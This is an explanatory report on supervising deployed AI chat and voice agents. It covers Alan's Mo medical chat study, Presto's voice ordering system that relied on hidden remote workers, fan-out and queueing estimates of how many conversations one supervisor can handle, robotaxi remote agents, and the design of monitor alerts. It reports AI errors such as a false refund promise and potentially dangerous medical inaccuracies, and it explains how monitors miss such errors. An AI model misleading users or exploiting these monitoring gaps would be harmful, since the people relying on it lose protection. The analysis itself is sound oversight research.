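The French health insurer Alan used a looser check in 2024. Its members could already ask physicians questions by text chat, and Alan added an AI called Mo that could answer instead. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) reports three weeks of results from that autumn. Alan offered Mo to patients in a random half of 926 eligible conversations, and 298 patients completed a conversation with it.

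Mo's messages went straight to the patient, and a physician had to rate each one within 15 minutes by choosing one of four icons. The lowest rating hid the message from the patient and required the physician to take over the conversation, after which Mo could not return. The physician could also stop Mo at any time. After the exchange with Mo ended, the physician had to read and assess all of it, then write to the patient to confirm or add to the advice.

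Physicians hid three of Mo's 1,265 messages and rated 45 as poor. Patients could still see the poor messages. When the physicians reviewed whole conversations, they found no inaccuracies in 95 per cent and potentially dangerous inaccuracies in one, though they considered no conversation dangerous overall. *Is AI ready for patients?*, Alan's public summary, goes further, claiming that no conversation raised safety concerns, thanks to the physicians' supervision. That claim is hard to accept as worded, given the potentially dangerous inaccuracies in one conversation.

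The 15-minute review limit was long compared with the conversations. Mo took a median of about 12 seconds to reply, and patients took 1.1 minutes. A completed conversation contained about four messages from Mo, so with three patient replies between them, the fourth would arrive roughly four minutes after the first. The conversation could then end about 11 minutes before the first review was due.

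I inferred this from typical values, and the physicians may have been much quicker. Lizée and colleagues give the limit but not the actual review times. They also don't say how long the three hidden messages had been visible, only that they caused no harm. The four-minute estimate may be too long. The median of 1.1 minutes includes patients' replies to physicians as well as to Mo, and according to Alan, 57 per cent of replies to Mo came within one minute.

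How much the delay matters depends on what the patient does next. A patient whom Mo wrongly tells to book a routine appointment loses little if a physician corrects the advice fifteen minutes later, but one who is wrongly told that two medicines are safe together may already have taken them. It was therefore important that the physician had to message every patient at the end, including those who had noticed nothing wrong, though the message could still arrive too late for a patient who acted at once.

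Patients rated conversations in the group offered Mo slightly higher than conversations with physicians alone (4.58 out of 5 compared with 4.42), though only about a fifth of patients gave a rating. Faster replies may have been one reason, as physicians took a median of 4.8 minutes to reply. The physicians who supervised Mo also judged its safety, and no independent reader checked for errors they had missed. Alan paid for the study and employed most of the investigators.

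Mo's role has since grown. In *Researching AI products*, Villeronce (2025), a researcher at Alan, describes it as a health assistant that receives photographs of members' skin and laboratory results and generates 30 per cent of the traffic to Alan's video and telephone consultations. Villeronce gives no new figures on safety or on how physicians review messages. The 2024 results may not apply to the current service, which handles material that the study excluded.

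### Remote workers behind a drive-through voice

Presto Automation sold a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants, and told investors that the system eliminated human order taking. *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), an order from the SEC, the US financial regulator, contradicts that claim. Presto accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

In September 2022 Presto launched a version that used its own technology. The software turned the customer's speech into text and displayed it to a worker elsewhere, often in the Philippines or India. The worker entered the order, and the system read a confirmation aloud to the customer. The software couldn't process any order without a worker. In June 2023 Presto began testing a more advanced version at a few restaurants, where workers still entered about 70 per cent of the orders until at least December.

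People also supervised the other 30 per cent of orders and stood ready to correct them, according to Presto Automation's *Form 8-K* (2023), a notice to investors. In the test restaurants, then, people did the central step in most orders and watched the AI do it in the rest.

Presto hid the people who were doing most of the job, and investors could not have learned about them from its headline figure. The company claimed a "non-intervention" rate above 95 per cent, but the rate counted only interventions by restaurant staff, so an order typed entirely by a worker in Manila still counted as one without intervention. Even by this definition, the average across restaurants using Presto's own technology was 85 per cent in December 2023. Almost a year earlier, one executive had warned colleagues that the AI was "doing NONE of the work".

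Still, the original arrangement shows how a person can take part in a spoken exchange without approving each sentence. A drive-through order is a short list from a fixed menu, so a worker can probably enter items while the customer is still talking. The voice then confirms what the worker entered. A bank could similarly have an employee enter each refund request before the voice agent announced it. The customer with the late fee might then have waited longer, and the bank would have paid for an employee on every call.

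It is hard to tell how well this worked at the drive-through, because neither the SEC nor Presto Automation gives measured reply times or error rates for the remote workers. In an internal message from January 2022, an executive said human help could raise accuracy to 95 per cent or more. The executive also wanted accuracy and delay to match an outside supplier's before Presto switched to its own system, so the company evidently knew that human help had to be quick as well as accurate.

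Presto later tried to remove the remote workers. The trade publication Verdict Foodservice describes a mode called "Pure AI", which attempts each order alone and passes it to restaurant staff when it detects that it can't finish. This saves labour, but it depends on the system detecting its own failures. If it confidently mishears "no onions" as "more onions", nobody will step in unless the customer objects. *Presto Automation Transitions to Presto Phoenix* (Mira, 2025) reports that the company sold its assets in December 2024 and took the name Presto Phoenix. The company continued to sell the voice system.

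### Comparing cost, speed and safety

| Deployment | When the person acted | What people changed | Delay before the user got a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| LearnLM, text chat | Before each message went out | 926 of 3,617 drafts | Time for the tutor to read and edit; not measured |
| AMIE, text chat | While the AI and the patient wrote | No chats stopped; remarks to patients on three occasions in 100 chats | None from supervision |
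| Mo, text chat | Up to 15 minutes after each message | 3 of 1,265 messages hidden; 45 more rated poor | None from supervision |
| Presto, voice | Before the system confirmed the order | Workers entered every order at first, and about 70 per cent in the later test | Not reported |

Reviewers applied different standards, so the third column can't be used to rank the AI systems. Eedi's tutors changed a quarter of LearnLM's drafts. They edited any draft they wouldn't have sent themselves, even if the only fault was an emoji. Alan's physicians hid about one in 400 of Mo's messages, but hiding one meant taking over the conversation, so they had good reason to leave a mediocre message alone. If Alan had used Eedi's standard, its physicians would presumably also have changed at least the 45 poor messages, raising the rate to about one in 26.

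There was a tradeoff between replying quickly and preventing errors. AMIE and Mo replied without waiting for anyone, so patients could read an error before a physician dealt with it. The tutors could keep an error from reaching the pupil, but every pupil waited for every message, including the three-quarters that needed no change. Presto's workers could also prevent a wrong order, but only by doing most of the work themselves.

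All of these arrangements still required substantial human labour. Only the LearnLM simulation has an estimate of savings, which was 14 per cent. AMIE's supervision added a physician to each case. Alan's physicians had to rate every message, review every conversation and write to every patient, and Lizée and colleagues do not report how long this took. An organisation that uses AI because it can't find enough tutors or physicians would gain rather little from AI checked in these ways, unless the checking became much faster than the work itself.

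The investigators at all three text services reported no harm to pupils or patients from anything the AI wrote. None of the studies included a group that used the AI without supervision, so it is unclear how much of this was due to the checking. The limits on what each AI handled probably helped. LearnLM discussed exercises with known answers. Mo left 640 of 1,566 conversations to people, including those with signs of mental distress. The Boston clinic tried to screen its patients in the same way, but two of the 114 who began a chat with AMIE wanted help with a pregnancy-related or mental health problem that their booking had not mentioned.

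## How many AI conversations can one person supervise?

The people who checked every message handled only a few conversations at once. AMIE's supervisors watched one chat at a time, and tutors in the LearnLM simulation reached an average of 3.5. To save much labour, a company needs a higher supervision ratio, meaning more simultaneous AI conversations per supervisor. The achievable ratio depends mainly on what the supervisor has to do. She can follow every word of only one or two calls, but she may be able to cover twenty if she only has to respond to alerts.

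### Listening to several calls

In *Some Experiments on the Recognition of Speech*, Cherry (1953) played one recorded message into a listener's left ear and a different one into the right, and asked the listener to repeat one of them aloud while it played. People found this easy, but they couldn't report a single word or phrase from the other message. They nearly always noticed if the voice in that ear changed from a man's to a woman's, and they always noticed a steady tone, but they did not notice when the message changed from English to German.

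A supervisor listening to two calls might therefore hear that a second customer had come on the line, but miss a false promise in the same call. Her task is a little easier than the one Cherry's listeners had, because she doesn't have to repeat anything. Stifelman tested a task closer to hers, in which people listened to one passage for its meaning while trying to catch particular words in one or two others. They got worse at both tasks as the number of passages increased.

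Other people's speech is especially distracting when it makes sense. In *Hearing in categories and speech perception at the “cocktail party”*, listeners recognised a target voice more slowly and less accurately as other talkers joined in, but they did better when the competing speech played backwards.

Crews in the command centres of US Navy ships have to follow several radio conversations at once. Brock, Wasylyshyn and McClimens, in *Word Spotting in a Multichannel Virtual Auditory Display*, name this as one cause of information overload. One remedy is to play the messages one after another at a faster speed. Listeners do much better that way than with simultaneous messages at normal speed, according to *Evaluating listeners’ attention to and comprehension of serialy interleaved, rate-accelerated speech*. This suits short radio messages that can wait a few seconds, but a supervisor following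 several continuous phone calls would fall further and further behind.

### Reading several calls

Software for supervising voice agents relies mostly on text. UltraCart's *AI supervisor*, the manual for one such product, describes a grid with a card for each live call. Each card shows the latest thing either side said, shortened to fit. The supervisor can open the full transcript, but can listen to only one call at a time.

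People can read faster than they can listen, but not fast enough to follow many calls at once. If the agent and the customer together produce 150 words a minute, someone reading at the average speed of 238 can follow about 1.6 calls. If a third of each call is silence, the limit rises to 2.4. The six transcripts on the bank supervisor's screen could add up to 900 words a minute, nearly four times what she can read, and she also needs time to check the payment log.

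So she has to choose which calls to read. To help her choose, UltraCart labels each call "healthy", "watch" or "intervene" and lists the most worrying first. The label depends mainly on how quickly the two sides take turns and how long the call has lasted, and according to the manual, supervisors should treat it only as a hint. Long silences and an agent that repeats itself are typical reasons for the most urgent label. The late-fee call had neither, so the software would probably have labelled it healthy.

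### The fan-out formula

Robotics researchers have studied a similar question: how many robots can one person direct? Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, base their answer on two durations. Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get it working properly again. They call the number of robots one person can direct the "fan-out":

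fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Suppose a robot can run for 60 seconds on its own and needs 20 seconds of attention when it gets stuck. While it runs, its operator has time to help three other robots, so she can direct four in total.

The same formula works for voice agents if each telephone line carries one AI conversation after another. Suppose conversations last five minutes, one in 20 needs help, and help takes two minutes. Each line then runs an average of 100 minutes between problems, so the fan-out is 100 ÷ 2 + 1, or 51.

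Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, tested the idea with simulated robots searching a maze. Eight people competed for cash prizes, with 18 robots available to each. They kept an average of 1.5 robots busy when the robots stopped at obstacles, and 5.1 when the robots could plan a route around them. In mazes with fewer obstacles, the average for route-planning robots rose to 9.1. The number one person can supervise therefore depends heavily on the machines and the task. It also depends on the screen, because the average for route-planning robots fell from 5.1 to 4.0 when people had to scroll to see the whole maze.

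Olsen and Wood also found that they couldn't predict neglect time well by testing the robots on their own. They had measured how long a robot ran before it got stuck, but people intervened sooner, either because they saw trouble ahead or because they didn't trust the robot. A company that measures how long its voice agent runs without failing could likewise overestimate how many conversations one person can supervise.

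Interaction time can be misleading too. Olsen and Wood divide it into checking which robot needs attention, recalling what that robot was doing, working out a solution and giving the command. The first two probably take longer with more robots. A supervisor with 51 calls would need more time to find and understand each problem than one with four, so each interaction might take longer than the two minutes in the example.

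### Problems that nobody notices

The figure of 51 also assumes that the supervisor notices each problem at once and that no two problems occur together. It leaves out false alarms as well, an omission that Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, criticise. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time a machine spends waiting for attention:

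fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If problems at the bank wait three minutes on average, the fan-out falls from 51 to 21. Even 21 may be too high, because a customer left waiting for three minutes may hang up, whereas a robot would only lose three minutes of work.

A machine may have to wait for its operator because she is busy with another machine or hasn't noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell measured both kinds of delay in an experiment with 12 people, most of whom had military or pilot training. Each person supervised four simulated drones on a bombing mission in two half-hour sessions. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 per cent of the waiting time in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one.

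Operators often failed to notice these problems even when they had nothing else to do. Cummings and Mitchell counted a problem as unnoticed only if the operator was not working on any other task at the time. In one typical case, a drone kept circling because its operator had forgotten to give the order to fire.

Better software reduced the capacity lost to waiting but did not eliminate it. The most automated version fired the weapons by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Including waiting time still lowered its estimated capacity by 36 per cent, and lowered that of other versions by up to 67 per cent. Operators struggled most with the version that predicted busy periods and suggested schedule changes. They spent so much effort improving the schedule that they overlooked drones in trouble. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough.

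The bank supervisor is in a similar position. Under the assumptions above, six lines would keep her busy only 12 per cent of the time, but she missed the false promise because nothing drew her attention to the right transcript.

### How long an alert waits

Suppose instead that every call that needs help produces an alert, and that the supervisor sees it as soon as she is free. A caller then waits only if the alert arrives while the supervisor is helping someone else, and queueing theory can estimate that wait.

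Each line produces one alert every 100 minutes on average, and each alert takes the supervisor two minutes, so one line occupies 2 per cent of her time. The average wait is the time each alert takes her, multiplied by the share of time she is busy and divided by the share of time she is free. With 20 lines she is busy 40 per cent of the time, so the average wait is 2 × 0.4 ÷ 0.6 minutes, or 80 seconds.

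| Lines for one supervisor | Share of time she is busy | Average wait for help |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | 10 seconds |
| 20 | 40% | 80 seconds |
| 35 | 70% | 4 minutes 40 seconds |
| 40 | 80% | 8 minutes |
| 45 | 90% | 18 minutes |
| 50 | 100% | Grows without limit |

The average wait grows much faster than the number of lines, so doubling the lines from 20 to 40 makes it six times as long. A supervisor with 50 lines has just enough time to handle the average number of alerts, so she can never catch up after a busy spell. Cummings and Mitchell cite research in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. The supervisor in this example would reach 70 per cent at 35 lines.

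The 80-second average understates how long many customers wait for help. Sixty per cent of those who need it get it immediately, but the other 40 per cent wait an average of three minutes and 20 seconds. About one in five of all those who need help waits longer than two and a half minutes, which is half the length of a normal call.

These results assume that alerts arrive at random and independently of one another. They also assume that help times follow an exponential distribution, so most are short and a few are much longer than average. If every case took exactly two minutes, the average wait with 20 lines would be 40 seconds. The supervisor is assumed to handle alerts in order, nobody hangs up, and each line keeps producing alerts at the same rate even while one of its customers is waiting. If a line produced no new alerts while a customer waited, the queue at 50 lines could not grow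 forever, but the average wait would still be about ten minutes.

The assumption that alerts are independent is probably the weakest. All the lines run the same software, so one fault can affect them all. If the payment system failed and all 20 customers needed help at once, the last would wait 38 minutes. The supervisor would need a way to pause every agent or stop all refunds, because she couldn't fix the calls one by one.

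### Sharing supervisors

A bank with 200 lines could give 20 lines to each of ten supervisors, or it could let all ten answer alerts from any line. Either way, there is one supervisor for every 20 lines, and each supervisor is busy 40 per cent of the time. But sharing the lines cuts the average wait from 80 seconds to about a fifth of a second, because an alert waits only if all ten supervisors are busy at once, which happens to fewer than 1 per cent of alerts.

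Even a smaller shared team would do better than ten separate supervisors. Six people sharing the 200 lines would each cover about 33, and an alert would wait 17 seconds. If a bank reported only the number of lines per supervisor, this team would look worse than a lone supervisor with 20 lines, although the team's customers would get help much sooner.

The disadvantage of sharing is that the person who answers has not followed the conversation. After two and a half minutes of a call at 150 words a minute, the transcript has 375 words, which take about 95 seconds to read at average speed. If reading adds a minute and a half to each case, the ten supervisors would be busy 70 per cent of the time, 22 per cent of alerts would have to wait, and the average wait would be about 16 seconds. The customer would also have to either wait while the supervisor read or explain the problem again.

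A supervisor with her own 20 lines would have much the same disadvantage, because she can't follow 20 conversations either. If she also needed an extra minute and a half for each case, her customers would wait more than eight minutes on average. Having her own lines gives her a real advantage only if there are few enough for her to follow, perhaps two or three.

Having supervisors share a pool of conversations does not help when a fault affects every conversation. Ten supervisors would take as long to clear 200 simultaneous alerts as one would take to clear 20.

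### The ratios companies report

Sanas, a speech-technology company, offers a product that lets one supervisor oversee up to four live AI calls. According to *Sanas Supervised AI for contact centers* (Foroudian, 2026), the product alerts her when to intervene. She can listen, send the AI private instructions, or take over the call and later hand it back. The product was available only by invitation in November 2026, and the article gives no data on how many errors supervisors catch. Under the assumptions above, a supervisor with four lines would be busy only 8 per cent of the time. She would have some time to read the transcripts, but not enough to follow all four calls in full.

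The software company Observe.ai claims a much higher ratio. Its product page, *Supervisor Agent*, advertises a "span of control" of 1 to 50 and warnings in under five seconds. The page is mostly about calls that human representatives handle, so the figure is weak evidence of how many AI conversations one person can supervise. The software monitors all 50 calls, and the supervisor responds to its warnings by coaching the representative or joining the call. The representatives can also notice their own mistakes and ask for help.

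Call-centre team leaders are a poor comparison because they don't follow every call their team takes. According to Observe.ai, leaders without software like its own check only "a handful of calls". The size of a leader's team is therefore weak evidence of how many conversations she can supervise.

Robotaxis are the largest example of one group of people supporting many machines. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies how they use remote staff. Waymo replied (2026) that about 70 remote agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one agent for every 43 cars.

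Only some of those cars are on the road at once. Waymo's cars drive about four million miles a week, or some 24,000 miles in an average hour. If they average 20 miles an hour, about 1,200 cars are moving at once on average, or 17 for each agent, with more in busy hours. The 70 agents also include the team that deals with collisions and the police, so fewer than 70 may be free for ordinary requests.

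Waymo's agents answer requests from the cars rather than watch them drive. The letter says a car sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation, such as a blocked road, and an available agent from a shared pool answers, usually within seconds. The car keeps driving itself while it waits and can reject the advice. Most requests need no answer because the car resolves the problem first. Tesla likewise says its operators monitor a queue of requests and connect to a car only when the software assigns them one.

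These companies have also planned for moments when no agent is free. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, says a truck must remain safe even if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the motorway. Zoox tracks how busy its remote staff are, and if necessary it brings in more people or reduces the number of robotaxis available. A bank could send new callers to human staff when its supervisors were overloaded. An equivalent of pulling over is harder to find, since the customer still has to wait on the line.

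A more basic difference is that a robotaxi can usually detect when it needs help. A blocked road stops the car or gives it a clear signal to send a request. The agent in the late-fee call had no such signal. Waymo's ratio would be a useful guide for voice agents only if they detected their own errors as reliably as its cars detect difficult roads.

The remote agent can also be wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' replies, describes a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out. Federal investigators found that the car had relied on incorrect information from a remote agent. The report does not establish why the agent made the mistake, but someone who joins for a few seconds has little chance to learn what happened before.

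All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often people intervene. Waymo treats that figure and its ratio of agents to vehicles as confidential, although its letter includes enough numbers to estimate the ratio roughly. Without knowing how often agents intervene, nobody outside the company can calculate how busy the agents are or how many more cars they could support.

Official ratios can also be weak evidence of how many cars one person can safely supervise, because they may not be based on safety alone. A commentary quoted by Human Progress (2026) says that Chinese regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three robotaxis, and have since relaxed the rule. It attributes the rule partly to safety and partly to concern about taxi drivers' jobs.

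| Arrangement | Ratio | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Sanas | 1 to 4 AI calls at most | Responds to alerts, listens, instructs the AI, takes over |
| Observe.ai | 1 to 50, as claimed on a page mainly about human representatives | Responds to warnings, coaches the representative, joins the call |
| Waymo | About 1 to 43 cars in the fleet; perhaps 1 to 17 on the road | Answers requests from any car |
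| Former Chinese rule | About 1 to 3 cars | Acts as remote safety operator |

### What a ratio needs to come with

A claim such as "one supervisor for 50 conversations" means little without a description of the supervisor's job. If she must notice errors herself, 50 is far too many, since she can follow about two calls at a time. If she only answers alerts, 50 may be reasonable, depending on how often alerts arrive and how long each one takes to handle.

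In the example above, 50 lines would overwhelm her. But if only one conversation in 50 needed help, she would be busy 40 per cent of the time and an alert would wait 80 seconds, the same as with 20 lines before. She would also be busy 40 per cent of the time if one in 20 needed help but each case took 48 seconds. A company should therefore report both the share of conversations that need help and the time each case takes, including the time spent finding the problem and reading the transcript. It should also count false alarms, because they take up her time too.

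The company should also say how many conversations are live in its busiest hour, since a daily average can hide long queues. If supervisors share the work, it should give the size of the team as well as the ratio. It should report how long customers actually wait, including in the slowest cases, and what the AI may say or do in the meantime.

Short waits don't prove that supervision works, because missed errors also shorten the queue. Suppose half of the customers who need help get none because their calls never trigger an alert. A supervisor with 20 lines would then be busy 20 per cent of the time instead of 40, and the average wait would fall from 80 seconds to 30. Planting errors in test calls could reveal these misses, and would also have tested AMIE's supervisors. Neither Foroudian's article on Sanas nor Observe.ai's product page reports such a test.

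## How should a supervisor be alerted?

A supervisor with 20 calls can read only one or two transcripts at a time, so she relies on alerts from an automated monitor for the rest. The value of these alerts depends on what the monitor can detect, how often it is wrong, and how much of the call remains when an alert arrives.

### From signal to action

Google sells supervisor assist, a monitor for AI agents that talk on the phone. According to Google Cloud's *User guide* for AI agents, it scans every conversation and shows supervisors only those that match an alert rule. The company running the agent writes the rules using either or both of two tools. The version for calls handled by human staff has the same tools, and its own *User guide* gives examples.

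The sentiment tool scores each thing the customer says from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), and a rule can send an alert when the score drops below a threshold. In Google's examples the threshold is −0.01, so almost any negative remark would trigger an alert. The other tool, AI coach, checks the conversation against conditions the company has written. A company can choose to be alerted when either tool finds a problem or only when both do.

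Supervisors mark themselves as available, and the software assigns calls to them in turn. A call that matches a rule appears on the assigned supervisor's dashboard. She can follow it there and click "Transfer to agent" if she thinks a person should take over. In Google's sample code, the AI then announces the transfer and hands over the call.

Sentiment analysis would have missed the late-fee call, because the customer was pleased. A condition such as "the agent promises a refund" would have caught it, but would also have flagged every genuine refund. To distinguish the two, the monitor would have to compare the promise with the payment log. Some alerts may have nothing to do with errors. Google Cloud's *Supervisor assist overview* suggests using the product to find callers who might buy something more, and those alerts would also take up the supervisor's time.

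Once alerted, the supervisor needs a way to respond. UltraCart lets her listen silently, send the AI a private instruction (a "whisper"), or take over the call, according to its manual. Genesys' *Monitor, coach, and barge into live voice interactions* describes similar controls for supervisors of human staff.

UltraCart recommends listening for about 30 seconds before deciding whether to take over, but the customer with the late fee would have hung up by then. A whisper to the AI, such as "Request the refund before you say goodbye", might have worked. But the supervisor would have had about six seconds to notice the alert, type the message and send it, and the manual says only that the AI "may" use it.

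A pause button, like the one suggested earlier for keeping the customer on the line, would suit this case better. The monitor could start the pause itself and alert her at the same time, so her reaction time would no longer matter, but every false alarm would then keep a customer waiting. She may also need a way to end a call, but that would be a poor response to a false promise, because the customer would leave still believing it.

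### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose the bank's agent has 10,000 conversations a day and 50 of them are harmful. The monitor catches 90 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. It produces 45 true alerts (90 per cent of 50) and about 498 false ones (5 per cent of 9,950), so only about one alert in 12 is real.

This happens because the base rate, the share of all conversations that are harmful, is low. There are 199 harmless conversations for every harmful one, so a small error rate among the harmless ones produces far more false alerts than there are harmful conversations. At two minutes each, the false alerts would take more than 16 hours of supervisors' time a day.

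As the AI improves and fewer conversations are harmful, a larger share of the alerts are false. If only five conversations a day were harmful, the same monitor would still send about 500 false alerts, and one alert in 112 would be real.

If the monitor still caught 45 harmful conversations but wrongly flagged only 0.5 per cent of the others, it would send about 50 false alerts. Nearly half of all alerts would then be real.

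Schools that use software to monitor pupils' accounts have a similar problem. Fortune (2025) reports an Associated Press analysis of more than 1,200 alerts that the program Gaggle sent to the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, over ten months. Officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including more than 200 false alarms caused by homework. About one alert in three was worth having, which is much better than one in 12, but the analysis doesn't show how many real problems the software missed. Someone also has to act on the true alerts. Benjamin Boudreaux, an AI ethics researcher quoted by Newsday, argues that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention in schools that have too few counsellors.

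### What a stricter threshold costs

The bank could reduce false alarms by raising the monitor's threshold, but the monitor would then miss more harmful conversations. Signal detection theory gives a way to estimate how many. In its standard model, the monitor gives every conversation a score. The scores of harmful and harmless conversations form two bell curves of the same width, which overlap. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the harmless ones has curves about 2.9 standard deviations apart. Moving the threshold along those curves gives these daily results:

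| Harmless conversations wrongly flagged | False alerts | Harmful conversations caught | Harmful conversations missed | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 498 | 45 | 5 | 8% |
| 2% | 199 | 40 | 10 | 17% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 32 | 18 | 39% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 22 | 28 | 69% |

Cutting wrongful flags from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent raises the number of harmful conversations missed from five a day to 18. To make that cut and still catch 45 harmful conversations a day, the bank would need a better monitor, perhaps one that could read the payment log.

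Which row is best depends on what errors and checks cost. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives a rule for an AI agent that must either act or ask a person. The agent should ask whenever its chance of being right is below

1 − (cost of a human check ÷ cost of an error).

If a check costs $2 of staff time and an error costs $40, the agent should ask its supervisor unless it is at least 95 per cent sure. The rule works only if the agent's confidence is accurate. An agent that overestimates its accuracy by five percentage points would act when it was only 90 per cent likely to be right. The expected cost of error would then be $4, twice the cost of asking.

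The same reasoning applies to a monitor. With these costs, an alert is worth sending even if it has only a one in 20 chance of being real. But the formula gives every check the same cost, so it leaves out how 19 false alarms might affect the supervisor's response to the twentieth alert.

### What false alarms do to people

People tend to respond more slowly, or not at all, to a warning that has often been false. This is called the "cry wolf" effect. In hospitals, the broader problem is called alarm fatigue. *Reducing the Safety Hazards of Monitor Alert and Alarm Fatigue* (Jacques and Williams, 2016) describes it as desensitisation in busy workers who hear frequent alarms, and cites research in which 80 to 99 per cent of heart-monitor alarms were false or clinically insignificant.

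The number of alarms can be very large. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded the bedside monitors of 461 adults in intensive care. The monitors triggered more than 2.5 million alarms in a month, according to UNC School of Nursing's *Modern monitoring systems contribute to alarm fatigue in hospitals*. That is roughly 5,400 per patient.

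An accurate alarm can still be useless. The international standard cited in *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* defines an actionable alarm as one that requires someone to intervene within a set time. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* found studies in which the share of actionable alarms ranged from under 1 per cent to 36 per cent. By this definition, an alert about a bank customer who has already hung up is actionable only if someone can still ring him back or correct the payment.

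Frequent alarms may slow people's responses, but the evidence is weaker than the term "alarm fatigue" suggests. Only two of the studies that Paine and colleagues reviewed tested the link. In one, nurses took an average of 57.6 seconds to respond to the patients with the most alarms, compared with 42 to 45 seconds for other patients. That study found no link between response time and false alarms in particular, so the nurses may have just been busier. In the other study, nurses responded more slowly when there had been more non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours. *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units* found that nurses who reported more non-actionable alarms also had higher fatigue scores, but a survey can't show which caused which.

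Reducing the number of alarms may not restore quick responses. Medical Xpress (2017) describes a hospital project that cut alarms from 4.5 to 1.3 per patient per hour, but four months later staff were responding no faster. Staff may need longer to trust the alarms again, or false alarms may not have been the main cause of delay.

Removing alarms can also do harm. In a randomised trial reviewed by Paine and colleagues, lowering the blood-oxygen level that set off an alarm from 90 to 85 per cent cut alarms by 61 per cent, but more patients had genuinely low oxygen. Waiting 15 seconds before sounding the alarm would have cut alarms by a similar amount, but might have delayed the detection of sudden, severe drops. A bank could use the same delay to filter out brief moments of irritation, but 15 seconds would be too long to wait after a false promise made just before the call ends.

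### How reliable an alert has to be

Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined earlier experiments and estimated that an automated aid becomes worse than no aid when it is right less than about 70 per cent of the time. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the US aviation regulator with 12 studies and a more formal method. They estimated the threshold at 65 per cent, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 39 to 72.

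Neither figure helps the bank much, because reliability also counts the harmless conversations that the monitor correctly ignores. The monitor that sends 498 false alerts a day classifies 95 per cent of all conversations correctly, but a monitor that never sent an alert would classify 99.5 per cent correctly.

Rein and colleagues had the same difficulty with a program that warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft may come too close. Its reliability was above the threshold if they counted every pair of aircraft it had correctly ignored, and below it if they counted none. They also looked for a minimum share of alerts that must be real. That figure would be more useful to the bank, but the studies varied too much to establish one.

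Even good automated aids help people less than they could. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley found that aids that were 85 or 96 per cent reliable made people better at detecting a signal. They also cite studies in which people using an aid fell well short of the best possible performance.

Misses may be worse than false alarms. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* tested people who were doing a second task at the same time. An alerting system with four false alarms for every miss improved both their accuracy and their work on the second task. The study concludes that a higher false alarm rate can be justified because systems prone to misses appear to harm performance. But at the bank's original threshold, there are about 100 false alarms for every miss, and results from a four-to-one system are little evidence of whether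 a supervisor would keep paying attention to alerts at that rate.

### Graded alerts

The bank could use two thresholds, marking the highest-scoring conversations as urgent and putting the other flagged conversations in a second list. With the thresholds in the table, 82 alerts a day would be urgent, and 32 of them would be real. The second list would have 461 alerts a day, of which 13 would be real, or about one in 35.

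The supervisor would then know which alerts to open first, and the monitor would still flag 45 of the 50 harmful conversations. But the second list is so unreliable that she may soon stop reading it, and then the 13 customers on it would get no help. A slower, more thorough automated check of those conversations might remove many of the false alerts before a person saw them.

UltraCart's "watch" and "intervene" labels are a simple form of grading, and Google Cloud's guide includes sample code that divides a running sentiment score into ten levels. A label like "intervene" is hard to interpret unless the supervisor knows how often it is right. "About two in five of these are real" would be more useful, but the bank would have to calculate the figure by checking a sample of past alerts, and update it as the agent changed. The case for showing likelihoods is plausible but unsettled, and *Dual-Task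 Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* calls for more research on their benefits.

The supervisor also needs to see why the alert appeared. Google's alert messages include a description of the rule that triggered them and the relevant scores. For the late-fee call, the most useful alert would state both the promise and the missing log entry, so she could judge it in a few seconds: "Agent promised a $35 refund. No refund request found."

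### How early an alert can come

An alert about a false sentence usually comes after the customer has heard the sentence. A monitor that tracks whether a conversation is getting worse can send an alert earlier, but with less certainty, since many conversations that start badly end well.

Often there is little to detect until late in a conversation. In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) had three AI models read failed conversations and rate how relevant each turn was to the failure. In customer-support chats, fewer than 5 per cent of turns were rated highly relevant, and the first of these came, on average, 73 per cent of the way through, compared with 84 per cent in appointment bookings.

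In a five-minute call with evenly spaced turns, those figures would leave about 81 and 49 seconds before the call ended. In the earlier queueing example, a supervisor with 20 lines took an average of 80 seconds to answer an alert, so she would join many calls as they were ending.

Baidya and colleagues built a monitor that combines two estimates. One rises early in the conversation but is less accurate, while the other rises only once there is stronger evidence. A company can adjust a single setting to get earlier alerts or more accurate ones, without retraining the monitor. In customer-support chats, its best accuracy was 81 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for a version that used only the early estimate. It was also 31 to 106 times faster than asking GPT-5.2, a large language model, to judge the conversation at each step, so the monitor's speed need not be the main limit on how early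 an alert arrives.

The monitor's training may limit it, however, because it learns from records of which conversations failed. If the bank's records listed the late-fee call as resolved, a monitor trained on them would learn to treat similar calls as successes.

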